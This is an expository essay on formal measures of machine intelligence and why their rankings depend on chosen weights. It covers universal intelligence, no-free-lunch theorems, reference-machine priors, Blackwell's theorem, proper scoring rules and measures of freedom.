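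Legg and Hutter don't think this counts against their definition, and they compare it with the mathematical definition of randomness. A random sequence has no significant regularity, but nobody can fully check for that, so statisticians test for many particular regularities. If randomness meant only passing those tests, a perfectly regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. This is a good reason to keep a definition separate from the tests for it, but it doesn't show that their definition of intelligence has the right weights.

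The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber object in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) that two agents get the same score if they choose the same actions, even if one needs so much computing time that it would never act in practice. Both points seem right. An agent's speed matters a great deal to anyone who has to use it, but not every measure of ability has to divide by the resources used.

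### Sampling programs at random

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a test they could run. They generated random programs, used each one as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. They didn't need to calculate complexities or apply weights separately, because random generation produces any particular short program more often than any particular long one.

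Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces a random symbol. In each cycle, a program had up to 1,000 steps to compute an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They had no way to check whether a program stayed within the cap on total reward, so they fixed the number of cycles and counted every reward equally. They also ran each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards flipped. Agents that acted at random therefore scored zero on average, as would any agent that ignored its rewards.

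Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had worried that about 16 very simple environments would carry some 95 percent of the weight. The programs that Legg and Veness generated were less concentrated among the simplest environments, partly because they discarded programs that had no instruction to read input or write output. Almost 40 percent of the programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and a significant share had 20 or more. By a length of about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

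In games of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that simulates a sample of possible futures, scored highest. Letting it simulate more futures raised its score.

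In shorter games, MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the other agents stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI builds a more complicated model of its environment, which takes longer to learn. The length of the game therefore affected which agent counted as more intelligent, so choosing a length meant choosing how to weigh early rewards against late ones, which the cap was meant to avoid. Changing the number of symbols available or the order of the output made little difference. But Legg and Veness tried only one programming language, and they called their result a single data point.

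### Adapting the test to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test that an examiner could stop at any time, with more time giving a better estimate. They include only environments where the agent can affect its rewards at every point, which excludes cases such as an environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent acting at random must average a reward of zero. To make an environment's complexity computable, they add the length of its program to the logarithm of the program's longest response time over a fixed number of cycles.

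The test starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond. If an agent averages a reward of $R$ in one environment, the next is about $1+R/2$ times as complex. For example, an average of 0.5 at complexity 4 raises the complexity to 5, and an average of −0.5 lowers it to 3. The time limit grows by half after each environment and passes one second after 35 environments, so the test can suit both fast programs and slow animals. An agent could fail on purpose to get easier environments, but its failures would count in its final average.

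In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version of the test that didn't adapt to the subject. Twenty people from a university department and a Q-learning program each moved around seven networks of three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil followed repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively in the cells they visited. Neutral symbols stood for the characters, so the subjects had to work out which was which. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

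Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned Q-learning's settings for this kind of environment, which gave it an advantage. They still concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough, because they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. They suspected the cause was the bias toward simple environments, which leaves little room for social interaction or for building on earlier knowledge.

This conclusion assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning in the sense that the test should measure. Legg and Hutter, however, had suggested that people might not have very high universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from human senses. An experiment with twenty people and seven environments can't settle the matter, and a larger one might not either, because the disagreement is partly about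 which environments should count.

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) describes a related experiment that used only programs. It compared Q-learning with a simple program that moved toward Good whenever Good was in a neighboring cell, and with an "oracle" that could foresee where Good would go next. Over 10,000 steps in one environment, the simple program averaged about 0.5, Q-learning about 0.63 and the oracle about 0.83. Across several hundred environments, greater complexity clearly lowered Q-learning's score but had little effect on the other two.

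The follower and the oracle had an advantage because their programmers had specified which character brought reward. Q-learning had to learn both this and how to get the reward, so its score has the same ambiguity that Legg and Hutter noted in tests on animals.

A proposal by Schaul and colleagues would reduce this problem by starting each test with a learning phase in which rewards don't count. The agent would decide when to start the scored phase. They prefer this to scoring improvement, because an agent could then gain by playing badly at first. They would also draw the environments from games, which are quick to run and interest many people. Human taste would then help decide which goals the test includes.

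## How the choice of weights decides the ranking

A test could include every possible problem and weight them all equally, rather than rely on human taste to choose the games. Under fairly general conditions, this seemingly neutral choice gives every agent the same score.

### Equal weights

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved this for search problems. A search problem has a finite set of points, each with a hidden value from another finite set. The points might be mixtures of chemicals, and the values their chances of curing a patient. A search algorithm checks one point at a time and can use the values it has already seen to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready count only checks of new points and score an algorithm only by the ordered list of values it finds, so computing time doesn't affect the score.

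A function $f$ assigns a value to every point, so each function is one possible problem. Let $d_m$ be the list of values found in $m$ checks. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list $d_m$, the theorem states that

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where both sums run over all possible functions. If every function has the same weight, the two algorithms are equally likely to produce any given list, so their average scores are equal too.

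An example with two points, each with a value of 0 or 1, shows why. There are four possible functions, and an algorithm can start with either point.

| Value at point 1 | Value at point 2 | Values found starting at point 1 | Values found starting at point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last two columns contain the same four lists in a different order. Each algorithm finds a 1 on its first check in two of the four functions, and any other way of scoring the lists would also rank the algorithms equally. With three points, an algorithm could use the first value to choose which point to check next, but this wouldn't help, because exactly half of the functions that fit the values found so far have a 1 at any given unchecked point.

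So an algorithm that climbs toward high values is no better at finding them, on average, than one that moves toward low values. Stockfish and WorstFish tie for a similar reason when winning and losing have equal weight. The tie between the two algorithms depends on the rule that they check only new points. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the theorem doesn't cover algorithms that revisit points and so can waste checks.

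Algorithms can tie even when the weights aren't all equal. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that they tie exactly when functions with the same values in a different arrangement have the same weight. In the table, only the two middle functions are rearrangements of each other. Suppose the function with its 1 at point 1 has a weight of 0.4, the one with its 1 at point 2 has a weight of 0.1, and the other two have weights of 0.25 each. Starting at point 1 then finds a 1 immediately 65 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for starting at point 2. A measure that ranks one of these algorithms above the other has to give more weight to some problems than to rearranged versions of them.

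Igel and Toussaint think the problems people want to solve are unlikely to meet the condition for a tie. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that this doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. If we swap the weights of 0.4 and 0.1, starting at point 2 leads by the same margin, and averaging over all possible weightings restores the tie. Like universal intelligence, an algorithm's score here is a weighted sum of its results. Only the results depend on the algorithm, so a high score means that they match the weights well.

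Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, extended the theorem from search algorithms to agents that collect reward. He considers environments with a finite number of states that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. If we change the reward for one action in one state, we get another environment in the collection, and an agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that reward. So every reward is equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores one half. Hibbard argues that the physical universe also never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. The problem with equal weights is that an environment's past behavior then provides no information about its future behavior.

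### Simplicity weights and the reference machine

Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights break the tie. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out that almost all functions are nearly random, so equal weights go mostly to problems without a pattern. They suggest spreading the weight evenly over computer programs instead, treating a series of coin flips as a program, which favors simple functions. Suppose one of 1,024 points has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0. If it is the first point, a very short program can describe the function, but specifying a typical point takes about 10 bits more. Checking the first point first is therefore a slightly better way to find the 1 than leaving that point until last.

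The advantage is small. Finding a single 1 among 1,024 points takes 512.5 checks on average if every location is equally likely, because finding a 0 rules out only that point. Functions with a single 1 are all fairly simple, so together they keep at least a fixed share of the weight however many points there are. Everitt and colleagues prove that the expected number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the number of points for every algorithm, although the share may be too small to matter in practice. Wolpert accepts that simplicity weights can separate algorithms, but regards them as one more assumption about which problems to expect.

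The weights also depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter's main reassurance is a theorem about translation. Any program for machine $V$ will run on machine $U$ if we put a translator in front of it. The translator's length depends on the two machines but not on the program, so for some constant $c$ and every environment $\mu$,

$$|K_U(\mu) - K_V(\mu)| \le c$$

For many purposes, the choice of universal machine makes little difference. When a simplicity-based predictor guesses the next bit of a computable sequence, the number of errors it can make has a limit proportional to the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine raises that limit by a constant, which hardly matters over a long enough sequence. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in the field as proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

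An intelligence score is different because complexity appears in an exponent. If $c$ is 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and the change needn't be the same for every environment. Even one bit can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with three environments, Agent A scored 0.275 and Agent B scored 0.244. If the simplest environment takes 3 bits instead of 2, its weight halves, and B scores 0.18 to A's 0.16.

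Hibbard gives an extreme example, a machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs a favorite environment and every other working program has to start with ten zeros. The favorite then gets half of the maximum total weight, and all the other programs together get less than a thousandth. The machine is still universal, since it can run any program after the zeros. But an agent's universal intelligence on this machine is little more than half its reward in that one environment.

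### The dogmatic prior

AIXI uses the same kind of weights, its prior, to predict the results of its actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. The paper discounts future rewards and scales their total to lie between 0 and 1.

Let $\xi$ be an ordinary weighted mixture of all computable environments, and choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves just like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ starts paying zero and continues to do so forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. They then mix the two:

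$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The new mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it qualifies as a universal prior.

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations and rewards, so no experience can shift their weights from $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the weights are about 99 percent and 1 percent. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. AIXI will therefore keep following $\pi$ as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.01, so it will never find out whether the threat was real.

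For example, suppose an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only a third of them right. An AIXI with this prior also gets a third right, although random guessing would get half. The threat fails only if AIXI takes just the next reward into account, because losing later rewards then doesn't affect its choice.

Leike and Hutter use this construction to attack the intelligence score. Some computable policies score very close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine. If we give AIXI a prior that is dogmatic about one of them, it will follow that policy for long enough to score close to the minimum too. If we put the dogmatic prior in the measure instead of in AIXI, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

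An even simpler way to rig the measure against an ordinary AIXI is to put 99 percent of the weight on an environment that gives no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes all agents tie. It requires that reward counts for only a fixed number of steps, say 100. Every program on the reference machine then starts with 100 extra bits, one per step, and each bit determines whether the machine flips the agent's two-way choice at that step before passing it to the environment. All patterns of flips have equal weight, so every series of actions has the same expected reward. This brings back the no-free-lunch result, even though the weights are nominally based on simplicity.

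These results show only that the definition doesn't rule out reference machines that make AIXI behave badly, not that AIXI behaves badly with a sensible one. Extra exploration can help AIXI overcome a bad prior, but AIXI would have to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and its score would depend on the machine as much as before. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Legg and Hutter, still describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in universal AI. Each reference machine has its own version of that endpoint, and an agent at the top of one scale can be near the bottom of another.

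### Looking for a natural machine

The dogmatic machine looks contrived, and Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to define a natural one. In effect, Müller imagined jumping at random between universal machines, with a jump being more likely when the translator between the two machines was short. If the proportion of time spent on each machine settled down, those proportions would measure how natural the machines were. Müller found that no such stable distribution exists.

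We could instead accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. We would still have to choose the standard machine, and a dogmatic machine can come close to passing. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, it needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, so this test would exclude dogmas about complicated policies more easily than a dogma about doing nothing.

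*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. They could still write programs in their favorite languages and use interpreters. This works well for keeping the constants in theorems small, which is its purpose in the paper. An agreed machine would also make intelligence scores comparable, much as the meter does for lengths. But unlike switching from meters to feet, switching reference machines can change the ranking, so that a different agent is the more intelligent of two.

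Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest a more modest requirement. They allow negative rewards and require every environment to be exactly as complex as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. They build a reference machine that meets this requirement by starting every program with a keyword that determines whether to flip the signs of the rewards. As in Legg and Veness's test, an agent that ignores its rewards then scores zero, so doing nothing can never earn a positive score. Stockfish and WorstFish also both score zero, since they choose their moves without looking at the reward.

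An agent that consistently seeks punishment gets a negative score on a symmetric machine. Alexander and Hutter compare it to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every answer right. They regard the score's absolute value as an equally valid measure, one of skill at pushing rewards to either extreme. This is a step toward separating competence from goals, but it leaves most of the weighting open, because their method can make any reference machine symmetric, including one that strongly favors chess.

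### Fewer environments, or many intelligences

Hibbard's own solution is to restrict the environments to programs in an ordinary programming language, with numbers for actions and observations, and to set lower and upper limits on program length. The lower limit prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The upper limit makes the number of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink toward zero as complexity grows. Hibbard sees this as useful because the programs serve as test questions, and longer ones are often harder. Short programs that use arithmetic also tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions, so the agent can learn from similar cases.

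This prevents the trick with the one-bit program, and the resulting weighting is more sensible, but it is not neutral. The designer still has to choose the language, the limits and the weight for each length, and Hibbard chooses numerical languages because they resemble the physical world.

Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be a feature, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, we could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. That seems fair if we say which kind of intelligence we mean. But the dogmatic prior also defines a kind of intelligence, and an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score on it. Anyone who thinks chess is a better test needs a reason from outside the formula.

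### Letting environments vote

Another option is to compare agents without adding up rewards. Requiring the better agent to do at least as well in every environment would be too strict, since Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposes an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there, regardless of how much more.

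With finitely many voters, this is limited by Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose a voting rule always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two candidates using only how voters rank those two. With at least three candidates, such a rule must make one voter a dictator. Here the dictator would be a single environment, which Alexander rejects as a measure of intelligence. For any agent in any one deterministic environment, another agent could earn the same reward by replaying a memorized list of actions.

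With infinitely many environments as voters, a voting rule doesn't need a dictator. Rules without one use a *free ultrafilter*, which classifies every set of environments as winning or losing. Exactly one of any set and its complement wins. The overlap of two winning sets also wins, as does any set that contains a winning set. No single environment wins on its own. Agent A is more intelligent than Agent B if the environments where A earns more reward form a winning set.

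Alexander uses these rules to prove general facts about intelligence. For example, two agents can form a team that acts as A if the first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. If we replace both members with more intelligent agents, the team becomes more intelligent. This holds because either the environments that start with an even number or those that start with an odd number form a winning set. The team ranks exactly equal to the member who acts in the winning set, and results in the losing set don't count.

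The ultrafilter is still a choice of weights, though an all-or-nothing one, and different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently. For a given list of environments, all free ultrafilters agree that agent A is better than agent B only if A earns more than B in all but finitely many of them. Nobody can write down an explicit free ultrafilter, so the method can rank actual agents only in such clear cases. Alexander acknowledges that these comparisons are purely theoretical.

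### Weighting by the actual world

Hibbard concludes that a useful measure depends on how its weights "abstract from our world". Perhaps each problem should therefore be weighted by how often agents meet it. Simplicity may be a poor guide to that frequency. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. They note that people disagree about what counts as simple, and that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, as particles and galaxies do.

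Estimating the weights from experience also requires an assumption, as Wolpert shows. Suppose Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. One rule predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another that Jones will start to win. If every possible pattern of future results has equal weight, neither rule does better on average, so past results give no reason to choose between them. Still, Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer methods that have done worse on new data. People with very different goals can share the assumption that methods that have done better will keep doing better, so it is the best candidate for a common basis for the weights.

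We can learn from observation how chess pieces move and how opponents usually respond, which helps us predict how the world will behave, but we can't learn from it whether a win or a loss should earn the point. We could weight each goal by how often people play for it, and Stockfish would then rank far ahead. A chess website might reasonably use that weighting, just as the makers of real benchmarks favor tasks that people care about, but someone who wants a program that is good at losing has no reason to accept it.

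What people with different goals can share is a score with its weights stated. In the example with three environments, anyone can check that Agent A beats Agent B under the original weights, whether or not they like those weights. If testers also publish the result for each environment, readers can apply their own. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for the three environments, from simplest to most complex, A leads whenever

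$$0.4\,w_1 > 0.3\,w_2 + w_3$$

A reader who gives the most complex environment at least half the weight of the simplest should therefore choose B, whatever the weight of the middle one.

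## When one agent is better for every goal

Some comparisons between agents have the same result whatever weights a reader gives the goals. The table gives invented success rates for three new agents on four goals, followed by their averages under three sets of weights.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Goal 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Goal 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Goal 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
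| Average with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Average with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Average with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every goal considered and better on at least one. A and B each dominate C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their ranking depends on how the goals are weighted. They tie if all four goals count equally, A ranks higher if the earlier goals count more, and B ranks higher if the later ones do.

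A beats C on every goal, so it also beats C in any weighted average of the goals. If C were better at even one goal, someone who cared only about that goal would prefer C. So A dominates C exactly when every possible weighting ranks A higher, which makes dominance a unanimous ranking as defined earlier.

Dominance also doesn't require a common scale for different goals. Suppose an agent gets credit only for succeeding twice in a row, and its attempts are independent. This squares each success rate. With equal weights, A then averages about 0.40 and B about 0.31, so they are no longer tied. A and B both still dominate C, because squaring doesn't change the order of the agents on any single goal.

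The drawback is that dominance often leaves two agents unranked. If results on different goals were unrelated and ties never happened, the chance that one of two agents dominated the other would be 1 in 8 with four goals and 1 in 512 with ten. Dominance is more common when agents that do well on one goal also tend to do well on others.

### Information that helps every decision-maker

The best-known theorem of this kind compares sources of information instead of agents. Statisticians call anything whose result depends partly on an unknown fact, such as a medical test, an *experiment*. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman proposed calling one experiment more informative than another if it lets a person do at least as well in every decision problem. Checking this directly would mean going through infinitely many decision problems, but the statistician David Blackwell found a way to check it without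 examining any of them.

Suppose one test for an infection is right 90 percent of the time and another is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the patient is infected. If we reverse the better test's result at random a quarter of the time, it will be right with probability $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7$. The weaker test is therefore equivalent to a *garbled* copy of the better one. A doctor with the better test could garble its results this way and then act as if using the weaker test, so the better test can't leave the doctor worse off on average, whatever the doctor's goal.

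Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbled copy of an experiment is never more useful than the original. It was harder to prove the converse, that if one experiment is better than another for every decision-maker, we can produce the other by garbling it. Blackwell proved this when the unknown fact has only two possible values, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with a finite number of results, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

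This result is unusually useful for anyone who wants a measure independent of ends. The definition of garbling doesn't mention a goal, but it picks out exactly the cases in which people with every possible goal agree. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes garbling as an objective criterion for when more information is "unambiguously better". But the criterion gives only a partial order, and it is easy to find two tests it doesn't rank.

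Suppose half of all patients have the infection. Test X detects every infection but also gives a positive result for half of the healthy patients. Test Y never gives a positive result for a healthy patient but misses half of the infections. A positive result from Y proves that the patient is infected. Neither result from X proves this, so we can't produce Y by garbling X. We can't produce X by garbling Y either, because only X can prove that a patient is healthy.

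Which test is better depends on the costs. The table shows the average cost per patient if the doctor makes the best use of each test.

| Cost of a missed infection | Cost of needless treatment | Average cost with X | Average cost with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When missing an infection is much worse than treating someone needlessly, a doctor with test X can safely leave patients who test negative untreated. Patients who test negative on Y still have a one in three chance of infection, so a doctor with Y has to treat everyone and might as well not run the test. When needless treatment is much worse, Y is the useful test and X might as well not be run.

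Blackwell's theorem guarantees that such a reversal exists for every pair of experiments that garbling can't rank. The proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a flat surface to separate a pattern of behavior that only the second experiment allows from all the patterns the first allows. The numbers that describe the surface then serve as the payoffs of a decision problem in which the second experiment is better. The theorem covers all possible payoffs, so this problem counts even if nobody cares about it in practice.

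We can rank more pairs of tests by considering fewer problems. Suppose one test is the 70 percent test, and another reveals the truth one time in ten and otherwise reveals nothing. Garbling can't rank them, since the 70 percent test is right more often but never gives certainty. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes a looser ordering that ranks the occasionally conclusive test higher. It shows that this ordering matches usefulness when the facts keep changing and the decision-maker can repeat the test many times before acting. Even this ordering doesn't rank X and Y, because X can be conclusive only about health and Y only about infection.

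The theorem also assumes that people make the best use of whatever they learn. An agent that misreads test results might do worse with the better test. So the theorem ranks the information agents have, and their skill in using it has to be compared separately.

### Accuracy scores as weights on decisions

Scoring forecasts requires deciding how bad each error is, even though prediction might seem a more neutral measure of skill. A forecast of frost can be accurate whether or not anyone has plants to protect, and in a review of definitions, Chen favored the ability to predict as the core of intelligence.

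A *scoring rule* gives a penalty based on the forecast probability $x$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. The two most popular proper rules are the Brier score, $(x-y)^2$, and the logarithmic score, which is $-\log x$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-x)$ if it doesn't.

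Suppose frost comes on one night in ten. One forecaster always gives it a 1 percent chance, and another always gives it a 30 percent chance. The 1 percent forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.130 (lower is better). The 30 percent forecaster has the better average logarithmic score, 0.441 against 0.470 (again, lower is better). Both scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but they rank these two forecasters' accuracy in opposite orders.

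Suppose a gardener can cover some plants for 1 dollar a night, and frost would do 20 dollars of damage to uncovered plants. Covering them is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 5 percent. Over ten nights with one frost, a gardener who trusts the 30 percent forecaster spends 10 dollars on covers, while one who trusts the 1 percent forecaster loses 20 dollars' worth of plants. If frost would do only 5 dollars of damage, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and trusting the 30 percent forecaster costs 10 dollars while trusting the other costs 5. The 30 percent forecaster is better for gardeners with thresholds between 1 and 10 percent, and the 1 percent forecaster is better for those with thresholds between 10 and 30 percent. Gardeners with other thresholds would do the same thing with either forecast.

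Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted total of losses at such thresholds:

$$S(x,y) = \int_0^1 S_\theta(x,y)\, dH(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold at which a decision-maker takes precautions, and $H$ sets the weight of each threshold. The loss $S_\theta$ is $2\theta$ for needless precautions, $2(1-\theta)$ for failing to prepare for an event that happens, and zero when the decision turns out to be right.

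The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives this. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below $x$ took needless precautions, and their losses add up to $\int_0^x 2\theta\, d\theta = x^2$. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above $x$ failed to prepare, and their losses add up to $(1-x)^2$.

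The logarithmic score weights each threshold in proportion to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so a threshold of 1 percent counts about 25 times as much as one of 50 percent. It therefore favors the 30 percent forecaster, whose forecasts suit gardeners with low thresholds. These weights don't describe any actual population of users because, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out, they have no finite total.

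Savage had described proper scoring rules differently in 1971, matching each rule to a convex function, meaning one that never curves downward. The more sharply the function curves at a given probability, the more weight the rule gives to decisions that have that probability as their threshold. So anyone who designs a proper score is choosing how much different decisions matter, even if they think only about probabilities.

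These reversals also happen with real forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Dublin forecasts had a logarithmic score of 0.587, while the Korean forecasts' score was infinitely bad because at least one of them gave zero probability to what then happened.

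The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the logarithmic score makes giving zero probability to something extremely improbable "an unforgivable sin", which he considered an unacceptable value judgment. Someone responsible for a dam might find that judgment reasonable, since wrongly ruling out a flood could be disastrous. Equal weights are also a value judgment, and they suit people whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

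Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold, a line called a Murphy curve. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's everywhere, that forecaster dominates and has the better score under every proper scoring rule. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's solar flare forecasts dominated the Korean ones. When two curves cross, a user can compare them at the threshold that matters for their decision.

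Even measures with no explicit weights for different errors can have implicit ones. One popular measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a classifier scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts a proof by Hand that, for classifiers whose probabilities are accurate on average, this amounts to averaging losses over an undesirable mix of ratios between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm. The paper instead has users fix the ratio and averages over how common the disease might be.

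Under every proper score, no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability given what the forecaster knows. By Blackwell's theorem, if two forecasters both report these probabilities and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one has an expected score at least as good under every proper score. But proper scores can rank forecasters differently when the forecasters make different kinds of mistakes, and most comparisons between real forecasters are like this.

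### Counting what an agent can choose

Economists have had a similar debate about freedom. They wanted to compare *opportunity sets*, the sets of options a person can choose from, and some hoped to do so without asking what the person prefers. This is closely parallel to measuring competence, because an agent's competence is what it can bring about.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for comparing how much freedom sets of options offer. Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom, since neither allows a choice. Adding a second option to a one-option set increases freedom. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

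Together, these axioms imply that freedom is simply the number of options. For example, a bus alone offers as much freedom as a train alone, and adding a car to each keeps them equal. Repeating this step shows that sets of the same size offer equal freedom and that larger sets offer more. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive principle".

Counting options avoids preferences, but the count depends on which options we treat as different. Counting outcomes to measure optimization power has the same problem. Painting half of the red buses blue would give passengers an extra option if we counted red and blue buses separately. We need some idea of what people care about to decide that the color of a bus doesn't matter.

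Sen (1990) replied in the same special issue with *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*. Sen objected to these axioms because we can't judge freedom without considering what is worth choosing. In one of Sen's examples, a person wants to walk home normally. By the first axiom, being allowed only to hop home on one leg gives this person as much freedom as being allowed only to walk. Sen thought this absurd, because the person wants to walk.

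The result depends mostly on the first axiom, that all single options are equally good for freedom. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the other two axioms and found that only a few rankings remained possible: counting options, counting them up to some maximum, or treating all sets as equal. Anyone who rejects counting should therefore begin by questioning the first axiom.

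Foster suggests comparing sets of options using a group of possible preferences. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference in the group, its best option is at least as good as the other's best option. Suppose one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. If we only count options, the sets offer equal freedom. But if every preference in the group ranks all the options in the first set above all those in the second, the first offers more freedom by Foster's method, even if the preferences differ on whether terrific is better than wonderful.

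With this method, one option can be better than another even under opposite preferences. In another of Foster's examples, a film fan sometimes wants as much dancing and as little fighting as possible, and at other times wants the reverse. The fan ranks four films in opposite orders in the two moods, so no film is better than another in both. But a choice between the top and bottom films is better in both moods than a choice between the middle two, because it always includes the fan's current favorite. A chess engine that can win or lose on request has the same kind of advantage over one that aims for a draw.

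As the group of preferences grows, agreement about which set of options is better becomes rarer. If the group includes every possible ranking of the options, one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains all of the other's options. The set of great, terrific and wonderful options then no longer offers more freedom than the set of bad, awful and dismal ones, because some ranking in the group puts the dismal option first.

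Sen's broader work also uses the word "capability", but to mean what a person can do or be, such as live a long life or move about freely. In the lecture *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987), he argued that combining different capabilities requires weights, and that choosing those weights is "inescapably evaluational". The lecture's figures for 1984 show that dominance alone can settle little.

| Country | National product per person (dollars) | Life expectancy (years) |
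|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2,340 | 54 |
| Mexico | 2,040 | 66 |
| Brazil | 1,720 | 64 |
| Sri Lanka | 360 | 70 |
| China | 310 | 69 |

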